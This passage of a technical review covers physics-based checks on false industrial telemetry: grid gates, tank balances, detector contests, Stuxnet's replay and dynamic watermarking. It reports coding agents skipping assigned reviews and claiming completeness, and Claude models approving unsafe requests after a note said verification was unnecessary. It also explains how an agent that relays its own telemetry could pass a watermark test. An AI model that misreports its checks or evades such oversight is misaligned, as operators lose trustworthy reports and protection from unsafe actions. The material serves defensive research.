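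The estimator does worse because it combines the false solar telemetry with the correct meter readings. The telemetry's stated accuracy is about the same as the customer meters', and there is far more of it, so four correct readings typically removed only 16% of the false shift in the estimated voltage. In the example, they would move the estimate from 3.0% to about 3.2%, when the true value is 4.2%, and the gate would predict 4.7% and approve the request. Even with sixteen meters, the estimator approved 15% of unsafe requests, about as many as the direct check did with one.

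The estimator performed much better when Xia gave all solar telemetry very little weight. It then approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, which is not significantly different from 8.4%. This solution requires the operator to decide in advance which channel is suspect, and its result is harder to audit than one addition per meter. But where only the requesting group's telemetry was false, the reweighted estimator beat the direct check by 8.1 points, because it could still use the accurate readings from the other solar systems.

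False data tailored to each method was more effective, even after Xia corrected a weakness that such attacks had exposed. With this data, 20% of unsafe requests passed the direct check with a trial step, and 78% passed the estimator with the added meters.

### When the records are wrong

An error in the utility's records can mislead both the agent and the gate, so a shared-evidence failure can happen without an attacker. The most dangerous error in the study was a wrong phase label. A feeder carries power on three wires, called phases, and a small solar system usually connects to only one. If the records list the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire.

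With one such label wrong, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Adding the predicted rise to customer-meter readings lowered this to 28%, and the trial step lowered it to 12%. The trial step helped because it measures the feeder's actual response. It made no difference under false telemetry, where the predicted rise was nearly correct. Most of the remaining failures came after a trial of only a quarter of the request, which produced a discrepancy too small to distinguish from noise.

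Customer meters are not fully independent here, because the utility uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on. When Xia used the solar systems' own voltage readings instead of the customer meters, the result without a trial step was almost the same, 29%. The solar telemetry was accurate in these tests and the error was in the records, so changing the source of the voltage readings helped little.

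*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that fits this distinction. Two pieces of evidence that share a source can still support each other, unless the source has a possible, uncontrolled fault that could affect the quantity in question. Under this rule, a customer meter counts as independent evidence when the concern is a compromised vendor cloud, but not when it is a wrong phase label.

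The gate did better with other errors in the records. When a line's impedance was 60% higher than recorded, unsafe approvals fell from 24% to 10%. When a solar system's automatic voltage control was off but the records showed it on, unsafe approvals fell from 12% to 3%. These are all errors in component equations. The ordinary bad-data tests alone caught a wrong switch status, the kind of error that disabled the Midwest ISO's estimator in 2003, but the gate then rejected every safe request until someone corrected the record.

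### Claude models facing false telemetry

The gate tests don't examine how the agent arrives at its requests. Xia also gave the requests to Anthropic's language models Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models could run the state estimator, predict the effect of a release, read up to twelve customer meters and try part of the release. They then had to approve each request fully or partly, reject it or pass it to a human. Each tool labelled its output with the source of the data.

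The models avoided the ordinary gate's failure, which Xia had expected them to share because their tools gave them the same false estimate. Without being told to verify anything, they read customer meters in 89% to 100% of episodes. Under false telemetry, they noticed that the meters showed higher voltages than the estimate, and they reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under false telemetry caused a violation, while a simple program that trusted the estimate carried out all 174.

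That is an encouraging result, though the 174 decisions cover only 29 requests, each tested with two versions of the false data and three models. The false data did not adapt to the models' checks. Even when nothing was wrong, the models released only 68% to 76% of the power in safe requests, while the independent gate allowed 96% when the trusting program made the requests.

The models' checking was voluntary, and a one-sentence note could weaken it. When Xia added a note from the company managing the solar systems saying that verification was not required, Haiku fully approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading any meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar systems making the request and none where the model predicted the largest rise. The note did not change Opus's decisions.

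Writing the verification procedure into the prompt had mixed results. No model then fully approved an unsafe request under false telemetry, though a partial approval by Opus ended 0.04% above the limit. With wrong phase labels, Haiku's violations fell from four to one out of 23 unsafe requests, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These differences are not statistically significant. Xia plausibly suggests that violations rose because a rule simple enough to state in a prompt is cruder than the gate's statistical tests, and a model may follow it in place of better judgement. A program that applied the written rules exactly let six of the 23 requests through.

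When Xia applied the independent gate to the decisions the models had made without it, the gate eliminated seven of eight violations and introduced no new ones. The remaining violation involved a wrong phase label.

A further experiment gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool and compared voluntary with mandatory use. The models could ignore the tool in the voluntary version, while in the mandatory version the simulated grid carried out a release only if the tool had approved exactly those settings. Haiku used the tool in 93% of voluntary episodes and Sonnet in all of them.

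Making the tool mandatory did not reduce violations by either model. Out of 164 episodes with an unsafe request, Haiku caused 10 violations when the tool was voluntary and 12 when it was mandatory, while Sonnet caused 11 and 14. These increases could easily be due to chance. Almost all the violations occurred after the tool had approved the request, usually with a wrong phase label, so forcing the models to consult it could not have prevented them. For a program that never consulted the tool, the requirement eliminated all 72 violations but also blocked every safe release. The requirement therefore protects mainly against an agent that skips the check. Reducing the check's own errors would require better evidence.

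Other studies give less reason to expect agents to notice false data on their own. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and made one tool fail during each task. The models noticed the problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked correctly. When two of the models were told to check every result, their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

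Xia's models were newer, but they also had a separate set of readings and a task explicitly about safety. Those conditions may explain the difference in results as much as the models do. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language models directed a simulated team defending a perimeter. The commander, which assigned every defender's task, accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes with falsified data. The team was less sensitive to conflicting reports when a fixed procedure outside the language models resolved them.

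An agent's own account of its checks is also weak evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were assigned to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Xia therefore recommends that the gate choose the meters itself and get evidence from sources other than the agent's tools.

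### Other published gates for grid agents

Most other gates for grid agents check an action's consequences but not whether the data they start from are true. In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), a planning agent proposes changes to fix overloads and abnormal voltages. A validating agent then tests the changes on a copy of the network model and reverses them if they make matters worse. This catches bad plans, but any errors in the original model are also in the copy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a similar check, which simulates the load on each line from the observed state and replaces any action that would overload a line.

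*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measured how much such a gate depends on its model. On a simulated 14-bus grid, the gate released none of the 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials simulating an agent under attack. A random generator, not a language model, supplied the actions, and the gate's own grid model also decided which ones counted as unsafe. The result therefore shows only that the software followed its rules.

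When Rafy made the true demand at each bus differ from the gate's figures by up to 20%, the gate approved 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20% less power than recorded, it approved 30.09%. The demand errors partly cancelled out, whereas the line rating errors all made the grid look safer than it was.

Rojas and colleagues compare language-model systems for grids and rate the verification in several earlier systems as implicit, partial or absent. Even an explicit check may establish only where a number came from. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control layer between language models and a model of the Greek transmission network. The layer allows only listed tools, limits the number of steps, requires an operator's approval for actions with side effects and takes every number it reports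 from the underlying software.

These four rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. Without the layer, one of the models never asked for approval before carrying out the 45 actions that needed it. However, in 11 of 310 runs on ordinary tasks, the model requested the wrong data series, date, hour or number of records. The answers still passed the layer's test because the numbers were genuine outputs of the software. The layer also flags missing or implausible measurements, but a false measurement within the normal range would probably also pass. An operator who approves an action based on those figures adds independent evidence only by checking them against another source.

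## A water treatment plant: mass balance in a tank

The residual tests on power grids compare readings taken at about the same moment. A tank stores water, so its balance equation also links each reading to the ones before it. A small error that repeats every second adds up to a large gap between the recorded level and the level calculated from the flows, even if no single reading looks wrong.

### The tank equation

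For a tank with vertical sides, the area of the base times the change in water level equals the volume that flowed in minus the volume that flowed out. The area is the only parameter. It is easy to measure and does not drift, but knowing both flows is harder.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) applies this equation to a tank at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design where researchers test attacks and defences on real equipment. SWaT purifies about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026). A valve that is either open or closed fills the tank, and a pump that is either on or off empties it. Each flow is zero or a known constant, so the controller's commands are enough to predict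 the level one second ahead. The residual is the gap between this prediction and the sensor's reading.

A leak would also cause a large residual, as at the pipe junction, and so would a stuck valve or a pump that failed to respond to a command.

### Single residuals and running sums

Suppose a tank with a base of 2 m² gains 0.6 m³ of water in ten minutes. Its level should rise by 0.30 m, but the sensor shows a rise of 0.22 m. The missing 80 mm is obvious over the full ten minutes, but if a detector checks the level every second, the error in each check is only about 0.13 mm. If noise gives each one-second residual a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, an error that small does not stand out.

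The usual threshold test checks each residual separately, whereas a cumulative test keeps a running sum S:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

Here r(k) is the residual at step k, and δ is an allowance slightly larger than the average residual size in normal operation. Ordinary noise therefore tends to shrink S, while a lasting error makes it grow. S cannot fall below zero, so a long period of normal operation does not offset later errors. When S passes its threshold, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

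In the example, noise alone gives residuals an average size of 0.16 mm, so δ could be 0.17 mm. The false readings raise the average to about 0.19 mm. S then grows by about 0.024 mm a second and passes a threshold of 4 mm in roughly three minutes. Noise alone would push S past the threshold only about once in five hours. A single-residual test with the same false-alarm rate would have about a one in five chance of raising an alarm during the ten minutes.

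The formula ignores the sign of each residual, so random errors do not cancel out and the test is less sensitive than one that kept the signs. S reaches only about 14 mm after ten minutes, although the level is wrong by 80 mm. If the noise were 1 mm a second, the false readings would add only about 4 mm to S, too little to distinguish from noise. Choosing δ is a compromise, because a small allowance lets noise build up into false alarms and a large one hides small lasting errors.

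Despite the advantage of a running sum, the vast majority of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed tested single residuals.

### Trials on the Singapore plant

SWaT also controls the acidity of its water. When the pH rises above 7.05, the controller starts a pump that adds hydrochloric acid, and it stops the pump when the pH falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes. Urbina and colleagues modelled how the pH responds to the pump and set both tests to a false-alarm probability of 1%.

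A falsified pH reading that kept the pump running set off alarms in both tests. In another trial, the pump kept running despite commands to stop, while its status signal read "off". The accurate pH sensor showed the water becoming more acidic when the model predicted the opposite, and only the cumulative test detected the discrepancy. The false status signal resembles an AI agent's report of an action it has not taken, but here an instrument outside the pump's control recorded the physical effect.

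The researchers then assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows the model, the test and its alarm threshold, and always stays below that threshold. The controller closes the tank's inlet when the sensor reads 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so water can spill only if the sensor reads at least 0.3 m too low. The researchers ran 20 of these undetected falsifications, which lasted about 40 minutes on average.

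With the single-residual test, a large amount of water could spill unless the threshold was so tight that it caused many false alarms. With the cumulative test, a threshold that gave one false alarm in about 170 minutes prevented a spill. That figure comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it is based on only about three false alarms. At that rate, a single tank would produce eight or nine false alarms a day, which is tolerable in a laboratory but probably not in a plant with dozens of tanks.

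The check on acidity was weaker because the physical model was poorer. The pH responds to acid nonlinearly and after a delay, so Urbina and colleagues had to fit their models to recorded data. The stronger opponent could lower the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the check used a linear model. This took more than five minutes with the best nonlinear model, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. The comparison used thresholds that gave a false alarm at least every two minutes, which no operator would accept.

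### Measuring harm instead of detections

In their first acidity trials, Urbina and colleagues detected every falsification with the cumulative test, but a similar linear model later failed to protect the plant. A detection rate depends on which attacks the researchers try. If the attacker adapts to every threshold, the rate is zero for both good and bad detectors.

Their alternative measures how far an undetected falsifier can push an important quantity, such as the water level, in a given time. They plot this harm against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less harm for the same time between false alarms. A good physical model reduces the harm because false readings must stay close to its predictions to avoid an alarm.

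Operators can also interpret the time between false alarms more easily than a false-alarm rate, which means little unless they know how often the test runs.

Urbina and colleagues also applied the measure to data from a large US water utility with more than 100 controllers. They could not attack a working utility, so they calculated the possible harm from recorded traffic. The cumulative test again did better, and it allowed even less harm when the model predicted a signal from both its own past and a second, closely correlated signal, provided that only one of the two signals was false. This is a form of redundancy, but it relies on correlation rather than a conservation law.

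The harm also depends on how the plant's controller works. In simulations of a power grid's frequency, a controller that responded to the accumulated error eventually cancelled the effect of a falsified actuator (a device that carries out commands), but not the lasting effect of a false sensor reading, because the controller had no other measure of the true frequency.

As with coordinated falsification on the grid, none of this helps against someone who controls every sensor and actuator. Urbina and colleagues also leave open what should happen after an alarm. In earlier work, some of them had the controller respond by ignoring its sensors and relying on the model's predictions. They checked that this response to a false alarm would never push the plant into an unsafe state. A plant run by autonomous software would need a similar guarantee.

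### Contests between detectors

A contest's scoring can also make detectors look better than they are. *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest, BATADAL, in which seven teams looked for attacks in simulated data from a water distribution network. The network, C-Town, is modelled on a real one and has seven tanks and eleven pumps. In one attack, a false level reading kept two pumps running for 60 hours and a tank overflowed. The operators' screens also showed a false level.

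The contest score gives equal weight to speed and accuracy. A detector that always sounds the alarm would score 0.75 out of 1, while one that never does would score 0.25. The organisers accepted this bias because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. A score of 0.78, for example, is therefore only 0.03 higher than that of a detector that always sounds the alarm.

*Model-based approach for cyber-physical attack detection in water distribution systems* (2018) reported the best result up to then on the contest data. Its detector combined a detailed hydraulic model with statistical anomaly detection, because hydraulic rules alone could not fully identify complex attacks.

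iTrust, the security centre at the Singapore university SUTD, runs contests on SWaT itself, in which teams attack the plant while researchers and companies test their detectors. iTrust's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) scheduled the latest contest for September and October 2025. One of SUTD's own detectors, Distributed Attack Detection, uses rules of physics and all 52 of SWaT's sensor values. SUTD says the developers improved it through repeated experiments on the testbed. Those experiments probably made it good at protecting SWaT, but they are little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

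### Moving a detector to another plant

Wolsing (2026) points out in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* that two industrial plants are rarely identical, yet most research focuses on particular protocols or industries. Small utilities may also lack the staff to model their own plant, but they still need protection. In a recent attack on a water facility in Texas, tanks overflowed for up to 45 minutes before anyone detected it, according to Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025) in *GeCos Replacing Experts*.

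The detector GeCo learns its equations from recordings of normal operation. It tries many combinations of signals in a few general formulas, keeps the best fit for each signal and applies a cumulative test to the residuals. For a tank at SWaT, the learned equation gives the level after one second as the current level, plus 0.192 times the inflow, minus 0.197 times the outflow, plus 0.009. Conservation of mass requires the constant to be zero and the two coefficients to be equal, since both depend only on the tank's area and the units. The learned coefficients differ by less than 3%, although conservation of mass was not built into GeCo.

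A tank is easier to model than the rest of a plant. Wolsing and colleagues cite a failed attempt by experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board, who spent months trying to model all of SWaT.

They compared GeCo with five other detectors on four datasets. Two were SWaT and BATADAL. The others came from WADI, a water distribution testbed, and HAI, which uses partly simulated equipment to combine power generation and water treatment. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught, with the number of false alarms in brackets.

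| Detector | SWaT (36 attacks) | WADI (14) | HAI (50) | BATADAL (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 86% (4) | 79% (0) | 90% (8) | 100% (0) |
| SIMPLE | 75% (18) | 64% (8) | 88% (4) | 71% (4) |
| TABOR | 56% (27) | 57% (3) | 46% (4) | 14% (2) |
| Invariant | 86% (182) | 43% (2) | 50% (12) | 100% (865) |
| Seq2SeqNN | 75% (36) | 64% (7) | 26% (14) | 14% (1) |
| PASAD | 44% (14) | 36% (3) | 16% (51) | 79% (32) |

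Seq2SeqNN, a neural network that predicts the next reading, fell from 75% on SWaT to 14% on BATADAL. SIMPLE, a set of four basic rules, held up better than most of the complex detectors. The researchers also collected 33 rules that experts had written for SWaT. Together these caught only 53% of the attacks, mainly because people tend to model only parts of a plant.

GeCo may perform somewhat worse in practice than its results suggest, because Wolsing and colleagues chose the settings of its cumulative test separately for each dataset. However, a wide range of settings worked about equally well on BATADAL, and GeCo with default settings caught all five attacks on a simulated chemical process without a false alarm. Searching for equations is also slow, and took 47 days for WADI on a server with 128 processor threads.

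Even at a single plant, normal operation changes over time. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set alarm thresholds on the residuals from GeCo and four machine-learning detectors so that each would flag about 1% of the normal training data. On later recordings from SWaT, the machine-learning detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal operation, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. The study does not identify the cause, but one plausible explanation is that operating habits change while the relation between flow and level does not.

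Regularly updating a detector's model of normal operation does not always improve detection. Shi and colleagues measured how often detectors rated a moment under attack as more suspicious than a normal one, where 50% is no better than chance. Updating raised this figure from 45% to 79% for one neural network on WADI, but lowered it from 89% to 52% for GeCo on SWaT. A long attack can become part of the data that defines normal operation, so that it no longer looks unusual.

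Most of these tests used laboratories or simulations. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 statistical detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recorded data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. None of them used conservation laws. Blakely altered both datasets in the same ways and allowed about three false alarms a day.

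The best classical statistical method flagged every altered moment for six of seven disturbances on the simulator and for five of the same seven on the real facility. Its detection rate for an artificial oscillation in the flow fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the facility. The neural networks' performance fell far more overall. The better of the two detected all of a slow sensor drift on the simulator but only 10% of it on the facility. No method detected replayed data on either system.

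The ranking of the detectors carried over moderately well, with about 78% of pairs in the same order on both systems. The two systems also involve different kinds of process, so Blakely does not attribute the drop to simulation alone. A utility could still use published results more safely to choose a detector than to predict how many attacks it would catch.

### Checks written by an AI agent

Language models can now do much of the engineering work that has limited physical checks to a few well-studied plants. In *PIA*, an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 reads a description of a plant and proposes equations, such as tank balances and the relation between a pump's flow and the pressures around it. Software estimates unknown constants, such as a tank's area, from data recorded during normal operation and measures how often each equation would raise a false alarm. The agent then revises its equations.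 The design process takes about three minutes. The finished detector is a fixed list of about twenty equations that engineers can read, and it runs without the language model.

The detectors that Opus wrote had an average F1 score of 0.878 on the BATADAL test data, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The comparison left out GeCo, which scored 0.823 on the contest's 14 attacks, so the advantage over other physical checks is probably much smaller. The contest data have also been public for years, so the model may have been trained on them.

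The physical equations helped most when the attacker hid the attack's effects. In four such attacks, the agent's detectors kept the alarm on for 82% to 99% of the time, while no other detector kept it on for more than 36%. In one of the four, the attacker replaced a pumping station's readings with genuine older ones, which were detectable because they didn't match live pressures at the next station.

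Another attack altered a tank's level reading before it reached a controller, while the level shown to operators stayed within its normal range. The agent's detectors flagged only 19% of this attack, and no other detector did much better.

The agent needed the plant's own records as well as knowledge of physics. Its F1 score fell by 0.28 when it had to write equations from the description alone. When it had the data but the signals had meaningless names, it still scored 0.858, because it could work out from the readings which signals were pumps and tanks. Clean records are therefore essential. In the contest, the agent had a full year of data that the organisers guaranteed was free of attacks. An operator who already suspects tampering would not have such data.

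## Replayed readings: Stuxnet and the use of hidden test signals

Clean records of normal operation can be used to train a detector, but a falsifier can also show them to operators as current readings, a technique engineers call replay. Blakely's statistical detectors all missed replay, and GridAnchor did badly when old agent messages were resent. The best-known case of replay is Stuxnet, malware built to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

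### What the screens at Natanz showed

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed Stuxnet's code together with the plant's design and found two attack routines. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of genuine sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The loop reached the control-room screens and any alarms that ran in software, so operators would have seen the plant running normally. The security company Symantec, which obtained an early version of the malware, also found that it replayed normal values to keep operators unaware.

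The later routine changed the speed of the rotors but did not replay recorded readings. It suspended the normal control program, which then stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory. A screen that read this memory would have kept showing the last values from before the attack, much as FirstEnergy's paper charts printed a flat line in 2003. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen value would have looked normal. Many accounts of Stuxnet, including *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), merge the two routines and describe a replay during the speed attack.

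It is uncertain how much damage either routine did. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers were infected, and that the centrifuge problems reported in 2009 could have had other causes. The plant's centrifuges had always been unreliable, and its operators were used to seeing grey dots on their screens for failed ones. The best independent evidence may have been the sound of the rotors. Langner thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard them slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

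### Why old readings still balance

Suppose someone records the three meters at the pipe junction at night, when they read 70, 42 and 28, and replays the recording during the day, when the true flows are 100, 60 and 40. The replayed readings balance because the real flows balanced when they were recorded. For the same reason, a recording of a tank satisfies the tank equation from one second to the next. It also contains the right amount of noise, so its residuals are the same as on an ordinary night.

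Replay is easier to detect if some readings are still live. If the first outflow meter shows the current value of 60 while the other two readings are replayed as 70 and 28, the balance is off by 18. The equations in *PIA* detected the replayed pumping station this way. A short loop can also be detected because it repeats its noise exactly, which real instruments almost never do. A program that searched for repeats could have found the 21-second loop at Natanz, but it would not detect a long recording played once.

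The controller's commands are also live, and a detector can use them to predict the next reading. But the controller calculates them from the replayed readings, so they soon resemble the commands it gave during the recording. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli worked out in 2009 when this happens. According to Satchidanandan and Kumar's account of the result, a plant is vulnerable to replay only if the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC) is stable. A and B describe how the plant responds to its current state and to commands, C describes what the sensors measure, L is the strength of the controller's feedback, and K is the weight the estimator gives to new readings.

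When a replay begins, the controller's estimate differs from the one it had at that point in the recording. Each step multiplies this difference by the matrix. If the matrix is stable, the difference shrinks toward zero and the residuals approach those of the recording. If it isn't, the difference grows until it triggers the alarm.

### A random signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, physical watermarking, adds a small random signal to each command and tests whether the readings respond to it. Replayed readings don't, because they were recorded before the signal was added. Sinopoli compared replay to burglars playing back old security video, according to the announcement of a talk in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*. In that comparison, the watermark is a guard who waves at the camera at random moments and checks whether the wave appears on the screen.

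The residual tests on grids and the running sums at water plants are passive checks, because they only examine readings that arrive anyway. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) calls watermarking an active defence, because the controller disturbs the system to expose false data. Moving-target defence and Xia's trial step before a solar release are also active in this sense, although the size of the trial step is not secret.

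A small air heater shows how the test works. Let x be the difference between the air temperature and its target, measured every second, and suppose that

x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) + u(k) + w(k+1).

Here u is the command and w is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The controller sets u(k) = −0.3x(k) + e(k), where e is the watermark. The watermark is a new random number each second, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 °C and a tenth of the disturbance's variance.

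The controller knows e, so it can predict the next temperature except for w. The detection statistic is the chi-square sum of the residuals r over a window of T readings:

g = Σ r(k)²/σ_w²

In normal operation, g averages T. During a replay, each reading contains the response to an old signal e′ but not to the current signal e, so the residual is w′ + e′ − e, where w′ is the old disturbance. The residual's variance is 20% larger than normal, and g averages 1.2T. Without a watermark, both e terms would be zero and g would still average T.

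### What the signal costs

The watermark makes the heater's temperature less steady, raising its variance by 10% and its standard deviation from 0.105 to 0.110 °C. A weaker watermark disturbs the process less but takes longer to reveal a replay. With the alarm limit three standard deviations above normal, a replay has an even chance of triggering the alarm after about 450 readings, or seven and a half minutes. If the watermark's variance were a tenth as large, the same test would need about 45,000 readings, or twelve and a half hours.

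The controller can do better by testing directly whether the readings are correlated with the signal. For the heater, this takes about 110 readings with the stronger watermark and 920 with the weaker one. But it does not remove the compromise between detection and control performance. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) describes its countermeasures as optimising the probability of detection "by conceding control performance".

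Adding the signal only some of the time is one way to reduce the disturbance it causes. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues limit how often the controller may add a watermark in normal operation, then find the policy that detects a replay soonest on average within that limit and a set false-alarm rate. The best policy depends on two thresholds for the estimated probability of an attack. This approach suits a plant where the disturbance is a serious problem but a short delay in detection is tolerable.

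Choosing the best signal also requires a model of the plant. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) present an algorithm that starts without a model and learns the plant's parameters as it runs. They prove that its signal converges to the best one. Presumably the readings must be genuine while the algorithm learns.

### What dynamic watermarking guarantees

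A replay is a fairly crude falsification. A falsifier with a model of the plant can instead invent readings that respond to commands as real ones would. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) re-examines Mo and Sinopoli's detector against a stronger adversary and proposes using several watermarks instead of one.

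Satchidanandan and Kumar set out to cover arbitrary false readings. In their method, called dynamic watermarking, the actuator applies u(k) = g(k) + e(k), where g is the command that the control rule gives for the reported readings z. For a plant with one sensor and coefficients a and b (0.6 and 1 in the heater), the actuator makes two tests:

1. The average of [z(k+1) − az(k) − bg(k) − be(k)]² must equal σ_w².
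2. The average of [z(k+1) − az(k) − bg(k)]² must equal σ_w² + b²σ_e².

The first test removes the watermark's expected effect and checks that only ordinary disturbance remains. The second leaves the effect in and checks that it is there. With the heater's disturbance variance scaled to 1, the averages should be 1.0 and 1.1. A falsifier who simulates the plant without knowing e produces 1.1 and 1.0, and fails both tests. The falsifier could lower the first average to 1.0 by inventing quieter noise, but the second would then fall to 0.9. A replayed recording fails the first test, though it passes the second if the watermark was already running when the recording was made, because it then contains an old signal of the right size.

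Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that false readings can pass both tests only if the distortion they add has zero average power, meaning that the long-run average of its square is zero. If the plant is stable, the gap between reported and true values also has zero average power. This holds as long as the watermark's actual values stay secret, even if every sensor is false, the sensors work together, and the falsifier knows the control rule and the watermark's statistical distribution.

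The guarantee is strong, but it applies to averages over unlimited time. A falsification that lasts ten minutes adds nothing to such an average, so protection in practice depends on tests over short windows, which produce some false alarms and miss some falsifications. The proof also assumes that the actuator has not been compromised, the network delivers messages unaltered, the disturbances follow a bell curve, and the plant is linear with known coefficients. Satchidanandan and Kumar concede that practically every real plant is nonlinear.

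The test also relies on component equations, because it predicts how equipment will respond. If the heater's true coefficient were 0.7 and the model used 0.6, the first average would rise by a little over 1% without any falsified data. This error hardly matters when a replay raises the average by 20%. With the weaker watermark, a replay raises it by only 2%, and model error could account for more than half of a rise that small.

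### Tests on inverters and a water tank

Most of the recent hardware tests involve solar inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current and respond within thousandths of a second. In *Secure Monitoring and Control of Solar Power Distribution System Through Dynamic Watermarking*, Xie (2023) argues that experiments are essential because real noise has no exact mathematical model, so a simulation cannot show whether a tiny signal survives it. In a laboratory system with two inverters, the test used by Xie's team also showed which inverter was under attack, because the variance rose only in that inverter's test. When the team attacked inverter 1 by adding harmonics, which are unwanted higher frequencies, its variance rose from 298 to 619, while that of inverter 2 stayed at 259. When the team attacked inverter 2 by reducing an amplitude to 90%, its variance rose from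 259 to 708, while that of inverter 1 stayed at 294.

The team also connected its detector to a real-time simulation of more inverters and delayed one inverter's data, which is similar to replay. The detector flagged the delay, but the current at that inverter had risen to more than 100 amperes, compared with 15 at an unaffected one, so an ordinary alarm would probably have caught it too. As of April 2023, a demonstration at a utility's solar farm in Indiana was still planned. *Cyber-Secure and Safe Operation of Solar Photovoltaic Power Distribution Systems* (2024) later reported tests on a 3-kilowatt inverter connected to the grid.

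Kumar's overview, Power Magazine's *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, mentions laboratory tests on a two-tank process and a model helicopter, and proving-ground tests on a self-driving car. It also describes a simulated attack on the system that adjusts power stations' output to keep the grid stable. The watermark test detected the attack after one minute, while an operator would normally have noticed it after eight.

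These results come largely from people who developed the method. Researchers at San Diego State University are less satisfied with it because the added signal distorts an inverter's output. *Irradiance-Driven Natural Watermarking for Detection of False Data Injection in PV Inverters* (Bjorndal, Balahewa and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in sunlight instead. Passing clouds make the voltage inside the inverter fluctuate unpredictably, and genuine output readings must reflect those fluctuations. Their detector flagged replays within 15 milliseconds, compared with 8 milliseconds for an injected watermark in earlier work.

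Falsification based on a model of the inverter was harder to detect. It showed up only when the internal voltage varied by 5% to 10%, so the method probably offers less protection under a steady sun. The method also assumes that nobody has falsified the internal voltage sensor, which is in effect its one source of independent evidence. *Cyber attack detection in renewable-rich IBR-dominated microgrids* (Balahewa, Bjorndal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a simulated local grid with five inverters. A replayed current looked normal on a graph, but the detector's indicators rose.

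Slow plants are harder to test because readings take longer to collect. The inverter detector takes a reading every tenth of a millisecond, so it has 150 after 15 milliseconds. A process that gives one useful reading a minute would need two and a half hours to provide that many. At SWaT, a controller also cannot add a small random amount to a command that only opens or closes a valve. *Time Constant* (2024) instead put the watermark in the timing, delaying a command by 5 or 35 seconds, and used a statistical test to check whether the distribution of the readings had changed as expected. A longer delay has a more visible effect on the water level, but if the command is to stop filling a nearly full tank, the water keeps rising during the delay. The researchers treat that as the worst case, and it limits how long a delay is safe.

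### When the suspect adds the signal

Satchidanandan and Kumar write that "any authorized party is also a potential adversary", but their guarantee covers only false sensors and assumes that the actuator adding the watermark is honest. An AI agent that commands equipment and also forwards its telemetry would act as both actuator and sensor. If it generates the watermark itself, it knows which response will pass the test and can report readings that contain it, whatever the plant is doing, so passing would not be evidence that the readings are true.

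Stuxnet had a similar position at Natanz, where it ran on the controller and controlled which of the normal program's commands reached the equipment. A watermark test inside that program might have caught the 21-second loop, because the recorded pressures would not have changed in response to a new signal. But malware with that much control could also have read the signal or suppressed the alarm.

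For a watermark to test an agent, a separate device would have to add the signal after the agent issues its command, hide the signal's values from the agent and run the test. The agent would then be in the position of a malicious sensor, which the theorem allows to see the true state of the plant. A language model has no fixed control rule, so the device would also have to base its predictions on the commands it actually received. The test would still check only the readings the agent reports, so an agent that reported the plant's state truthfully could pass while sending the plant harmful commands.

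## Chemical plants: mass and energy balances on the work of AI agents

Chemical plant operators use balances to test and correct their meters. Several studies in 2026 also applied balances to designs and operating decisions made by AI agents, though only on computer models of plants. When a balance fails on such a model, the cause is a mistake in the model or in the agent's work, not a bad meter or a leak.

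### Data reconciliation

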